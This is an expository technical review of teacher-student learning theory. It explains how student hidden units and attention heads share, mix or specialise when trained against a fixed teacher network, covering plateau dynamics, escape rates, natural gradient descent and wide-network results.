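# How student heads specialise or share work when trained against a fixed teacher

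## What a student, a teacher and a specialised head are

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs come close to a set of targets. In most applications, such as translation, nobody can write down the rule behind the targets, so researchers have nothing to compare with what the trained network has learned internally. The teacher-student setup provides a comparison by using a known network to generate the targets. The researcher fixes this network, the teacher, records its outputs on random inputs, and trains a second network, the student, to reproduce them. Physicists began studying neural networks in the 1980s with methods from the theory of disordered magnets, and *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) reviews how the teacher-student setup became a standard tool in that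 work.

The student and the teacher usually each consist of several interchangeable parts whose outputs are summed. After training, we can therefore compare each student part with the teacher's parts to see which one it resembles. Sometimes the student and teacher parts match one to one. In other cases, several student parts learn the same piece of the teacher, one part learns a blend of pieces, or a part contributes nothing useful. We cannot tell which of these has happened from the error alone.

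The setup also lets researchers choose the target and isolate what changes. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025), for example, starts the student with exact copies of the teacher's first and last layers, so that training changes only the middle one, and repeats each setting with 100 different random teachers. However, the inputs are typically random numbers and the teachers are small, so a theorem about such a student may not hold for a language model that learns from text.

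### Hidden units and attention heads

In the oldest studies the parts are hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in the input $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve $g$, often an S-shaped one. A student with $K$ hidden units computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\, g\!\left(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $w_k$ is the list of input weights of unit $k$ and $v_k$ is its output weight. The teacher has the same form, with $M$ units and fixed weights $w^*_m$. When every output weight stays at the same fixed value, the network is a committee machine: the units vote, and each vote counts equally.

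An attention head is a part of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Its input is a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), which form the rows of a matrix $X$. The head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which yields positive weights that add up to one. The head's output at each position is the sum of the values with these weights:

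$$h(X)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)XW_V.$$

The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, and large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, so the formula divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. A head whose weights all fall on the previous token copies something about that token forward. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer, so that one layer could attend to several things at once.

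Vaswani and colleagues stack the outputs of the heads side by side and multiply the stack by one more matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the result is identical if each head has its own output matrix and the layer adds the heads up. A layer of heads is thus a sum over parts, as a layer of hidden units is. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, write both as

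$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{H}\phi(x;u_i)\,v_i,$$

leaving out any layers before and after. For a hidden unit, $u_i$ holds the input weights and $v_i$ the output weight. For a head, $u_i$ holds the query and key matrices and $v_i$ the value matrix. Whatever they prove for a general $\phi$ applies to both, and in that sense a head is a hidden unit of a larger kind: it reads a whole sequence where the hidden unit reads one vector, and it emits vectors where the hidden unit emits a number.

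In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) reduce each head to a single weight vector and average the heads' outputs, which makes the layer a committee of heads. Their teacher is a few hidden directions planted in the data, which the heads have to find, rather than a separate network. Much of the work on attention uses planted directions like these, or the fixed matrices that generate a synthetic text, as the teacher.

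### Loss, gradient flow and overlaps

Training lowers a loss, a measure of the student's error. The population loss averages the squared gap between student and teacher over all possible inputs:

$$\epsilon=\tfrac12\big\langle\,(f_{\text{student}}(x)-f_{\text{teacher}}(x))^2\,\big\rangle .$$

The training loss is the same average over the examples actually available, and a student can push it down by fitting accidents of a small sample. Theorists often set that problem aside by drawing a fresh random example for every step. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) describes this one-pass procedure as equivalent to stochastic gradient descent on the population loss itself. When the steps are also small enough, the randomness of single examples washes out and the weights $\theta$ follow gradient flow, a differential equation:

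$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}.$$

The flow always decreases the loss $L$ and stops only at stationary points, where the gradient is zero. A stationary point may be a minimum or a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in at least one other. Near a saddle the gradient is tiny, so the weights change slowly and the loss curve looks flat for a long time, until the weights have moved far enough along a falling direction for the loss to drop quickly. This flat stretch is called a plateau.

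Following every weight through such a run would be hopeless, but for random inputs a few summary numbers suffice. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, use the overlaps

$$R_{in}=\frac{w_i\cdot w^*_n}{d},\qquad Q_{ik}=\frac{w_i\cdot w_k}{d},\qquad T_{nm}=\frac{w^*_n\cdot w^*_m}{d}.$$

$R_{in}$ measures how far student unit $i$ points in the direction of teacher unit $n$, $Q$ compares student units with each other, and $T$ compares teacher units with each other. Given the output weights, the population loss depends only on these quantities, which physicists call order parameters. One student network studied by Goldt and colleagues has four hidden units and 784 inputs, so it has 3,136 input weights. Its $R$ has 16 entries and its $Q$ has 10 distinct ones, and these 26 numbers are enough to predict its whole learning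 curve. Goldt and colleagues proved that, for smooth and bounded $g$, the gap between this prediction and an actual training run shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the input dimension.

Because the parts are added together, swapping two of them leaves the output unchanged. Zhang and colleagues state as a theorem that, because of this permutation symmetry, two units with exactly equal weights at some moment receive equal gradients, and gradient flow keeps them equal from then on. Two parts can become different only if something already distinguishes them, normally the random starting weights. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026), a transformer whose heads all started from identical values learned one attention pattern and got no further.

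### Two teacher units and two student units

A small case makes these definitions concrete. Take a teacher with two hidden units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have squared length $d$, so that $T$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Fix all output weights at 1, draw the inputs from a standard normal distribution, and use the S-shaped curve $g(x)=\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$, one of those in Goldt and colleagues' paper. The average in the population loss then has a closed form:

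$$\epsilon=\frac1\pi\Big[\sum_{i,k}\arcsin\tfrac{Q_{ik}}{\sqrt{(1+Q_{ii})(1+Q_{kk})}}+\sum_{n,m}\arcsin\tfrac{T_{nm}}{\sqrt{(1+T_{nn})(1+T_{mm})}}-2\sum_{i,n}\arcsin\tfrac{R_{in}}{\sqrt{(1+Q_{ii})(1+T_{nn})}}\Big].$$

A student with all weights at zero has a loss of 1/3. The table gives the overlaps $R$ for three better students, where T1 and T2 are the two teacher units.

| | Unspecialised: T1 | T2 | Specialised: T1 | T2 | Relabelled twin: T1 | T2 |
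|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unit 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Student unit 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The specialised student computes $g(w_1^*\cdot x/\sqrt d)+g(w_2^*\cdot x/\sqrt d)$, which is the teacher's own function. The twin computes the same two terms in the opposite order, so both students give the same output on every input and have a loss of exactly zero. Since the data can't distinguish them, which one training reaches depends on the random initialisation.

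In the unspecialised student, both units have the same weights, a scaled-down sum of the two teacher vectors. At the best scale, $1/\sqrt6\approx0.41$, the loss is about 0.012, or about 3.5 per cent of its starting value, even though neither student unit matches one teacher unit more than the other.

This point is a saddle. Lengthening or shortening the two identical vectors together raises the loss. But if unit 1 leans a little towards the first teacher vector and unit 2 leans equally towards the second, so that $R$ has 0.61 on the diagonal and 0.21 off it, the loss falls to about 0.008 and can keep falling from there to zero. For a very small lean, the reduction in loss is proportional to the square of the lean, so a student that starts with nearly identical units stays near the saddle for a long time. Specialisation is the departure from this point, when student parts stop being alike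 and align with different teacher parts. Goldt and colleagues observed this sequence in a student with four units. Its overlaps with the teacher stayed roughly equal through a long plateau, of the kind physicists had already described in 1995, before each unit settled on one teacher unit.

### Low error and recovery

A student recovers its teacher when its parts equal the teacher's, up to relabelling and any other change that leaves the function the same. The unspecialised student comes close to the teacher's outputs without recovering it. With linear units, a student can even match the outputs exactly without recovering the teacher. If $g(x)=x$, the output depends only on the sum of the weight vectors, so a student whose two units both equal the average of the teacher vectors has zero loss, while every entry of $R$ is one half. More data or longer training would not help, because the teacher's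 outputs contain no information about how the sum splits. Gabrié and colleagues note that specialisation requires non-linear units.

Yüksel and colleagues point out that moving an invertible matrix between a head's query and key matrices does not change its attention weights, so heads should be compared by the product of the two matrices. In their task, each token depends on several groups of earlier positions, and the division into groups is also not unique, because several sets of attention patterns and feature matrices generate the same data.

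### What the student parts can end up doing

A one-to-one match is the outcome in the specialised columns of the table. In the other outcomes the correspondence fails in different ways.

Sharing means that several student parts together represent one teacher part, each contributing a fraction of its output. If a student unit matches a teacher unit and has output weight 1, adding a second unit with the same input weights and giving the pair output weights $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$ leaves the function unchanged for any $\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for any kind of unit, including heads, and that if the smaller network was at a stationary point, the larger one is too. The error therefore does not depend on how many parts share the job or in what proportions.

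Averaging resembles sharing but has a statistical benefit. If the teacher's outputs contain noise, several student units may each learn an imperfect version of the same teacher unit, and the student's output weights can combine these versions so that their errors partly cancel. Gabrié and colleagues call this a denoising solution. It requires the copies to have different errors, whereas sharing works just as well with exact duplicates.

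Mixing means that one student part overlaps with several teacher parts. The unspecialised student is an extreme example, because both its units mix in the same proportions. Goldt and colleagues found more lasting mixing when they trained a student with five ReLU units (units that output zero for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones) on a teacher with two. All the student units ended up overlapping to some extent with the teacher units, and no clean assignment emerged.

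A part is redundant if it adds nothing the student needs. When the same experiment, with five student units and two teacher units, used S-shaped units instead of ReLU and fixed the output weights at 1, the student specialised and had three units left over. Goldt and colleagues describe these three as being trained to match teacher units whose weights are zero. They carry no information about the teacher, and when the labels are noisy they fit the noise, so the final error grows with every unit added.

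Heads can also differ from one another without being specialised. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found a regime, at low sample complexity (few training examples per input dimension) and weak regularisation (a small penalty on large weights), in which heads diverge because each fits different chance patterns in the training data. The overlaps between heads show that they differ, but their overlaps with the planted directions show that they have not picked out separate features. A claim of specialisation therefore needs evidence from overlaps with the planted directions, and pictures of two heads attending to different tokens are not enough.

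### Competition and cooperation

The literature on heads uses "competition" and "cooperation" in different senses. Some papers describe competition between whole algorithms inside a network, for example two circuits that could each solve a task. Catteau and colleagues use "collaboration" for heads that together implement a circuit no single head contains. Yüksel and colleagues use the terms more narrowly, and their sense is the one that matters for how heads divide up a task. In the competitive phase of training, all heads move toward the same dominant pattern. In the later cooperative phase, one head switches to a new pattern while the others adjust to compensate. No head gains at another's expense in either phase, because all of them follow the gradient of one common loss.

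Competition in this sense can end with the heads sharing a pattern equally. For a simplified model with $h$ identical heads and a suitable initialisation, Yüksel and colleagues prove that every head attends to the dominant position at the end of the competitive phase and carries exactly $1/h$ of the matching feature matrix. With four heads, each holds a quarter of the strongest pattern, and none has learned any other pattern.

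## Hidden units stall together, then take one teacher unit each (1995 to 2026)

Hidden units also go through a stage of equal sharing, which theorists worked out in detail three decades before anyone did so for heads. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla followed a student and a teacher with the same number of hidden units through a whole training run. The student's units first settle on one compromise between all the teacher units and stay close to it for a long time. Each then moves towards a different teacher unit.

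### The equations of motion

Saad and Solla used the soft committee machine, a model that Biehl and Schwarze had proposed. The earlier two-unit example is a small case of this model, with output weights fixed at 1 and erf as $g$. Training changes only the input weights and uses each example once.

Write $a_i=w_i\cdot x/\sqrt d$ for the sum that enters student unit $i$ and $b_n=w^*_n\cdot x/\sqrt d$ for the sum that enters teacher unit $n$. After each example, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

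$$w_i\;\to\;w_i+\frac{\eta}{\sqrt d}\,\delta_i\,x,\qquad \delta_i=g'(a_i)\Big[\sum_n g(b_n)-\sum_j g(a_j)\Big].$$

The bracket is the student's error on this example, which is the same for every unit. Two units' updates differ only in the slope $g'(a_i)$, which depends on each unit's weights, so units with similar weights get similar updates.

One example changes the overlap $R_{in}$ by only $(\eta/d)\,\delta_i b_n$. Over $d$ examples these small changes add up to about $\eta$ times the average of $\delta_i b_n$, so the convenient clock is $\alpha$, the number of examples divided by the input dimension. When $d$ is very large the randomness of single examples averages out, and the overlaps follow differential equations:

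$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\langle\delta_i b_n\rangle,\qquad \frac{dQ_{ik}}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\langle\delta_i a_k\rangle+\eta\,\langle\delta_k a_i\rangle+\eta^2\langle\delta_i\delta_k\rangle .$$

The last term comes from the length of the steps, because a random step lengthens a weight vector even when its direction is not useful. The term vanishes in gradient flow.

For the erf curve all these averages have closed forms, which Saad and Solla write out in a companion paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*. The one that drives $R$ is

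$$\langle g'(u)\,v\,g(z)\rangle=\frac2\pi\,\frac{C_{vz}(1+C_{uu})-C_{uv}C_{uz}}{(1+C_{uu})\sqrt{(1+C_{uu})(1+C_{zz})-C_{uz}^2}},$$

where $C_{uv}$ is the average of $u\,v$. Since $u$, $v$ and $z$ are always sums entering student or teacher units, every $C$ is an entry of $Q$, $R$ or $T$, and the equations refer to nothing else. A student and a teacher with three units each need 15 equations, whatever the input dimension. Saad and Solla derived the equations by a physicist's argument, and Goldt and colleagues supplied the proof in 2019.

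### The compromise that all units reach

Saad and Solla solve the equations for perpendicular teacher vectors of equal length, as in the two-unit example. They drop the $\eta^2$ term and look for a stationary point at which all student units are alike. Suppose every student-teacher overlap equals $R$ and all $K$ student vectors coincide, so that every entry of $Q$ has the same value. With $K$ teacher units, the condition $dR/d\alpha=0$ becomes

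$$\frac{(1+Q)-KR^2}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}}=\frac{KR}{\sqrt{1+2Q}} .$$

The left side is the pull of the teacher's output on a student unit, and the right side is the opposing push from the student's own output.

A second relation comes from geometry. Training with small steps removes every part of a student vector that lies outside the space spanned by the teacher vectors. A student vector with equal overlaps must then be $R$ times the sum of the teacher vectors, and its squared length is $Q=KR^2$. If we put this into the balance condition and square it, we get a quadratic equation for $R^2$,

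$$K^2(2K-1)R^4+2K(K-1)R^2-1=0,$$

whose only positive solution gives

$$R^*=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}},\qquad Q^*=C^*=\frac{1}{2K-1}.$$

Here $C$ stands for the overlap between two different student units. It equals $Q$ because the student vectors coincide. At this point the arcsines that contain $Q$ and those that contain $R$ in the error formula all have the same argument, $1/(2K)$, and the error reduces to

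$$\epsilon^*=\frac K\pi\Big[\frac\pi6-K\arcsin\frac1{2K}\Big].$$

For two units, this is the unspecialised student described earlier, with overlaps of 0.41. The table gives the values for other sizes and a time constant, which the next part explains.

| Units $K$ | Shared overlap $R^*$ | Plateau error | Share of the untrained error | Time constant $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.408 | 0.0116 | 3.5% | 15.2 |
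| 3 | 0.258 | 0.0203 | 4.1% | 21.7 |
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.0745 | 4.5% | 65.9 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.751 | 4.5% | 631 |

The share levels off at $1-3/\pi$, about 4.5 per cent, which is exactly the fraction of the teacher's output that no linear function of the input can reproduce. So with many units, the student on the plateau has learned only the linear part of the teacher. Learning that part removes most of the error, so training can look nearly finished from the loss curve even though no student unit has matched a particular teacher unit.

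Saad and Solla checked this analysis by solving the full equations for $K=M=3$ with $\eta=0.1$. The overlaps moved quickly to the symmetric values, stayed there for a long plateau, and then split. On the plateau, the overlap between different student units matched the predicted 0.2, but the squared lengths of the student vectors exceeded 0.2 by a gap $\Delta$ that grew with the learning rate. The gap comes from the $\eta^2$ term, because noisy steps keep giving each student vector a component outside the space spanned by the teacher vectors. These components are uncorrelated between units and raise the error by $\frac K\pi\sqrt{\frac{2K-1}{2K+1}}\,\Delta$, or about $0.8\,\Delta$ for three units. A larger learning rate shortens the plateau but increases the error on it.

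### How the units separate

The symmetric point is a saddle, and the student units leave it through a change in $R$ alone. Each student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises by a small amount $r$, and its overlaps with the other $K-1$ fall by $r/(K-1)$ each. These overlaps enter the error formula through a sum of arcsines, which all have the same slope at the symmetric point. The rise and the falls therefore cancel, and the error doesn't change at first order. As a result, the student units are already separating while the loss curve is still flat. The student-student overlaps $Q$ and $C$ start to differ only later.

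Small deviations in this direction grow exponentially:

$$r(\alpha)=r_0\,e^{\eta\alpha/\tau},\qquad \tau=\frac{\pi}{2K}(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}.$$

For large $K$ the constant $\tau$ approaches $2\pi K$. Saad and Solla give $\tau$ for equations with the learning rate taken out, so it is a value of $\eta\alpha$, and dividing it by $\eta$ gives the number of examples per input dimension. With three units and $\eta=0.1$, the deviation grows by a factor of $e\approx2.7$ every 217 examples per input dimension, or every 217,000 examples for a network with 1,000 inputs.

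The growth rate is proportional to the shared overlap $R^*$, because a student unit that leans slightly towards one teacher vector gets an extra pull towards it that scales with the existing overlap. As $K$ increases, each student unit spreads its weight over more teacher units, so $R^*$ shrinks like $1/K$ and the escape slows in proportion.

Because the asymmetry between units grows exponentially, the length of the plateau also depends on the starting point. The time to escape is roughly $(\tau/\eta)\ln(1/r_0)$, where $r_0$ is the initial asymmetry. Overlaps between random vectors are of order $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension, so the plateau lengthens with the logarithm of $d$. If the initial asymmetry is 1,000 times smaller, a three-unit student trained at $\eta=0.1$ needs about 1,500 more examples per input dimension. Saad and Solla's run started from overlaps below $10^{-12}$,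 which random vectors would reach only with an input dimension of about $10^{24}$. This choice explains much of why the plateau in that run is so long and clean. A plateau would still occur with a much larger initial asymmetry, because the asymmetry would grow at the same rate.

Once the split is under way, each student unit's main overlap grows to 1 and its other overlaps decay to zero. The error then falls exponentially to zero, provided the learning rate is not too large. Near the perfect solution two modes control the approach, and one of them turns unstable when $\eta$ exceeds

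$$\eta_{\max}=\frac{\pi}{K}\,\frac{75-42\sqrt3}{25\sqrt3-42}=\frac{\sqrt3\,\pi}{K}\approx\frac{5.44}{K},$$

to first order in $1/K$. Above this rate the student can't settle on the teacher even if its units have found the right partners.

The time constant grows like $K$ and the largest safe learning rate falls like $1/K$, which suggests that the number of examples per input dimension needed for each factor of $e$ grows roughly like $K^2$. This estimate is rough because the formula for $\tau$ assumes small steps and neglects $\eta^2$ terms, which matter near $\eta_{\max}$.

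The hidden units leave the plateau together when all teacher vectors have the same length. With a graded teacher, whose units differ in importance, Saad and Solla found that the escapes happen one after another, in order of the teacher units' importance.

The erf activation function is convenient for the integrals, but the pattern isn't specific to it. Straat and Biehl (2019), in *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, derived the corresponding equations for ReLU units and found similar behaviour. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025), in *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, obtained analytical results for the ReLU overlaps at any learning rate.

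### What lengthens or removes the plateau

Perpendicular teacher vectors are the easy case. If two teacher units point in similar directions, one compromise imitates both of them well, and the student has little to gain from telling them apart. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, studied this with two student and two teacher units, varying the angle $\kappa$ between the teacher vectors. Close to the saddle, the angle $\theta$ between the two student vectors obeys

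$$\frac{d\theta}{d\alpha}=c\,\theta\,\sin^2\kappa,$$

where $c$ is proportional to the learning rate and changes little with $\kappa$. For perpendicular teacher vectors this reproduces Saad and Solla's time constant of 15.2 for two units. At an angle of 30 degrees the constant rises to about 65, so each factor of $e$ takes four times as many examples. In their numerical solutions the length of the plateau grew roughly as $\kappa^{-3}$, which is steeper than the $\kappa^{-2}$ that this escape rate would give by itself. Simulations with 1,000 inputs and unconstrained random starting weights showed the same behaviour.

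A different training rule can avoid the saddle. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the weights changes the network's output distribution. Ordinary gradient descent takes tiny steps in directions that barely affect the output, and natural gradient descent enlarges those steps. Pulling two identical units apart is such a direction. Near the saddle, Inoue and colleagues find

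$$\frac{d\theta}{d\alpha}=\frac{2\eta\tan^2(\kappa/2)}{\theta}.$$

The speed now increases as the student vectors come closer together, so the saddle repels them. Solving the equation from $\theta=0$ gives $\theta=2\tan(\kappa/2)\sqrt{\eta\alpha}$. This solution doesn't depend on the initial asymmetry, so it lacks the logarithm that lengthens the plateau in ordinary gradient descent. In their numerical solutions, almost no plateau appeared at any angle.

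These results hold for small learning rates. Rattray and Saad, in *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*, found that at larger rates random fluctuations of the gradient bring the plateau back, and its length again seems to grow with the logarithm of the input dimension. When they gave each method its best learning-rate schedule, natural gradient descent was still clearly faster for a two-unit student with one, two or three teacher units. It also had a lower error on the plateau, because the student vectors stayed shorter, and its time near the symmetric state grew more slowly with the size of the task.

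The main obstacle is the Fisher matrix, which depends on the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs are Gaussian and their dimension $d$ is much larger than the number of hidden units, inverting the matrix takes only about $d^2$ operations. For real data, the distribution may be far from Gaussian and hard to estimate. Rattray and Saad assumed that the matrix was available.

Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, looked for the update rule that lowers the expected error most with each example. In simulations with 5,000 inputs, their rule shortened the plateau drastically when student and teacher had two units each. It lengthened the student vectors and pushed them in opposite directions, which amplified the small differences between units. It removed the plateau for a teacher with a single unit.

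Their analysis also shows why a rule that optimises only the next step can fail. Early in training, nothing in the data yet indicates which way to break the symmetry, and the student would reduce its error fastest by behaving as a single unit with a doubled output. But it would then never leave the plateau. The optimised rule is also hard to use in practice, because it depends on the overlaps between student and teacher, which a real learner doesn't know. Vicente and Caticha suggest estimating them during training, but leave open how well the rule would work with wrong estimates.

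### Networks as wide as their input

The theory so far keeps the number of units fixed while the input dimension $d$ grows. In modern networks the two are often comparable, and following every overlap breaks down. With 200 units in each network, there are already 60,100 overlaps. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) treats a student and a teacher of equal width $K$, where $K$ grows in proportion to $d$. It follows the distribution of overlaps, through the averages of their first power, second power and so on, rather than each individual overlap.

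The activation function can be written as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials ($x$, $x^2-1$, $x^3-3x$ and so on). For Gaussian inputs, the loss then becomes a sum with one term for each degree. The term of degree $\ell$ depends on the overlaps only through their $\ell$-th powers, and its size depends on $\mu_\ell$, the coefficient of the degree-$\ell$ polynomial in the activation function. The student learns the terms roughly in order of degree.

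The linear part comes first, after a number of examples of order $d/\eta$. To match it, the student only has to make the sum of its weight vectors equal to the sum of the teacher's. The quadratic part follows after about $d^2/\eta$ examples, and requires

$$W^{\top}W=W^{*\top}W^*,$$

where the rows of $W$ and $W^*$ are the student's and the teacher's weight vectors. This condition fixes the student only up to a rotation among its units. Each student unit can be a blend of all the teacher units, with no single overlap larger than chance, about $1/\sqrt d$, and the quadratic part will still be exactly right. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe the first two stages as collective, since the student has acquired the teacher's first two components without any unit having found a partner.

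Four summary numbers, two for the linear part and two for the quadratic part, are enough to predict the loss up to this point. The prediction assumes that overlaps follow a Gaussian distribution. This is true at the start, and histograms from simulations support it during these stages. With 400 units and 100 inputs, the predicted loss closely matched simulations for ReLU, tanh and ELU until each student reached its plateau. For a purely quadratic activation, the prediction held until the loss reached zero.

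On the plateau, the student's error is twice the part of the teacher that lies beyond degree two. Half of this error is what the student hasn't learned. The other half comes from the student's own higher-degree terms, which don't yet match the teacher's and so act as noise. In Saad and Solla's narrow networks, this noise disappears for large $K$ because the student vectors can shrink. Zhou and colleagues fix the total length of the student's weights, so the noise remains.

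Specialisation starts when individual overlaps stand out from the Gaussian bulk. What drives it is the lowest degree $r$ above two at which the activation function has a non-zero coefficient. For tanh, erf and ELU, $r=3$. For ReLU, whose cubic coefficient is zero, $r=4$. An overlap $R$ between one student unit and one teacher unit then grows, on average, as

$$\frac{dR}{dt}\approx\frac{2r\,\eta\,c_r^2}{Kd}\,R^{\,r-1},\qquad c_r^2=\frac{\mu_r^2}{r!},$$

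where $t$ counts single examples. In a narrow network every overlap already has the finite value $R^*$ when specialisation begins, so small deviations from it grow exponentially. In a network as wide as its input the shared overlap, of order $1/K$, is much smaller than the chance overlaps of order $1/\sqrt K$. Growth has to start from the largest chance overlap that each student unit happens to have, about $\sqrt{\log K/K}$. At a power of two or more, growth from such a small value is very slow at first. Integrating the equation from there gives

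$$t_{\text{spec}}\sim\frac{1}{\eta\,c_r^2}\,\frac{K^{1+r/2}}{(\log K)^{(r-2)/2}} .$$

For ReLU, doubling both the width and the input dimension at a fixed learning rate doubles the time to learn the linear part and quadruples the time to learn the quadratic part. The time until the hidden units specialise grows almost eightfold.

This formula ignores gradient noise. Noise together with the fixed total weight length shrinks each overlap a little at every step, and at the start of the plateau this shrinkage can cancel the growth unless the learning rate is small. The largest admissible rate falls as the network gets wider, and at that rate the time to specialise becomes

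$$t_{\text{spec}}\sim\frac{K^{r}}{(\log K)^{r-2}} .$$

A single student unit learning a single teacher unit needs about $d^{\,r-1}$ examples. The wide network needs about $K$ times as many, because each student unit must match one of $K$ teacher units when the teacher outputs only their sum.

Zhou and colleagues trained networks with $K=d$ up to 560 at a fixed learning rate of $\eta=0.1$, using activation functions built to have $r$ equal to 3, 4, 5 or 6. They recorded the time at which the student's matched overlaps rose 0.1 above their plateau level. These times followed the noise-free formula for every $r$, although the noise estimate suggests that the learning rate would need to fall as the networks grew.

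Their explanation is an effect they call quadratic shielding. After the first two stages only the degree-$r$ part of the error remains, but each example still produces a noisy gradient that also pushes on the linear and quadratic parts of the student. These pushes would hide the weak signal if they accumulated, but any push that spoils the linear or quadratic match raises the loss, and training corrects it on the short timescale of the second stage, long before specialisation. Only noise that leaves both matches intact can build up, and it is much weaker. This raises the largest admissible learning rate and shortens the best specialisation time by a factor of $\langle g'^2\rangle/c_r^2$, about 75 for ReLU, but leaves the power of $K$ unchanged.

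The argument assumes that the corrections are fast enough to keep the weights on the set where both matches hold. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this at each step, so the assumption was tested on 16 copies of a student that had reached the plateau, with 100 units and 100 inputs. Each copy was trained on different data, and the test measured how far their overlaps drifted apart. Over short times the drift rate was proportional to $c_r^2$, as it would be without shielding. Over times longer than the quadratic stage takes to relax, it was proportional to $c_r^4$, as the argument predicts. The specialisation times are still estimates, not theorems, because they also assume that the overlaps keep growing at a comparable rate outside the Gaussian regime. They apply only when every example is fresh, and networks that see examples repeatedly can learn some directions much sooner.

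Odd activation functions such as tanh and erf have no quadratic part, so the student goes straight from the linear stage to specialisation. The full shielding argument doesn't apply to them because there is no quadratic match to protect.

The activation function also affects how the units specialise. With tanh, some student units temporarily point in opposite directions and their outputs cancel, but eventually each one aligns with its own teacher unit. ELU units align correctly from the start. ReLU's components beyond the linear one are all even, so for those components a unit pointing exactly away from a teacher vector fits as well as one pointing along it. Some ReLU units therefore specialise with the wrong sign. The fixed output weights can't compensate, so the student's error stays above zero even though every unit is matched to a teacher unit. Early in the split, several student units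 may also align with the same teacher unit before a one-to-one matching forms.

Width also changes the error on the plateau. Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, computed it for ReLU students. Their theory describes students in equilibrium for a given amount of data, so its plateau is a range of dataset sizes rather than a period of training. When the teacher has many units but far fewer than there are inputs, a student of equal width has a plateau error of $\frac14-\frac1{2\pi}$, about 0.09, before it specialises. A student wider than the teacher has a lower plateau. When student, teacher and input all have the same size, the calculation gives a constant error of $\frac14-\frac3{4\pi}$, about 0.01, and no specialisation at any finite ratio of examples to weights.

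Both numbers fit the stages that Zhou and colleagues describe. Once both papers' losses carry the same factor of one half, a ReLU student that matches only the teacher's linear part has an error of 0.09, and one that also matches the quadratic part has an error of 0.01. Afanah and Rosenow interpret the low plateau as the error of a student with essentially random weight vectors, which is doubtful because their calculation leaves out a term in the squared overlaps between student units. For random vectors in as many dimensions as there are units, this term is $1/(8\pi)$, about 0.04, which is larger than the plateau error. A student has to arrange its weight vectors to match the quadratic part before it can reach 0.01. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, students of this shape reach that error after about $d^2/\eta$ examples, and with many more examples they leave the plateau and specialise.

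## How many examples hidden units need before they can specialise (1992 to 2026)

In online training the student gets as many fresh examples as it needs, so the open question is how long its units take to separate. A fixed training set of $P$ examples, however, may not contain enough information to tell the teacher's units apart. Physicists studied this case by letting training run to equilibrium and then asking whether the typical student has specialised.

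### Free energy and training temperature

Suppose every gradient step on the training set also adds a little random noise to the weights. The weights never stop moving, but after a long time the probability of finding the student at weights $W$ settles to

$$p(W)=\frac1Z\,e^{-\beta P\,\epsilon_t(W)},$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the training loss and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The noise level $T=1/\beta$ is the training temperature. At a high temperature the student often has a sizeable error, and at zero temperature it has the lowest training loss available.

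A low error alone does not make a state likely, because some states include many more weight settings than others. In high dimensions very few vectors point close to a given teacher vector, while a huge number overlap slightly with all of them. The entropy $s$ measures this: it is the logarithm of the volume of weights that have given overlaps $R$ and $Q$, divided by the input dimension $d$. At high temperature, the typical student minimises the free energy

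$$\beta f=\frac{\beta P}{d}\,\epsilon-s .$$

With few examples, the entropy dominates and every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. As $P$ grows, the error counts for more, and at some point a specialised student has the lower free energy.

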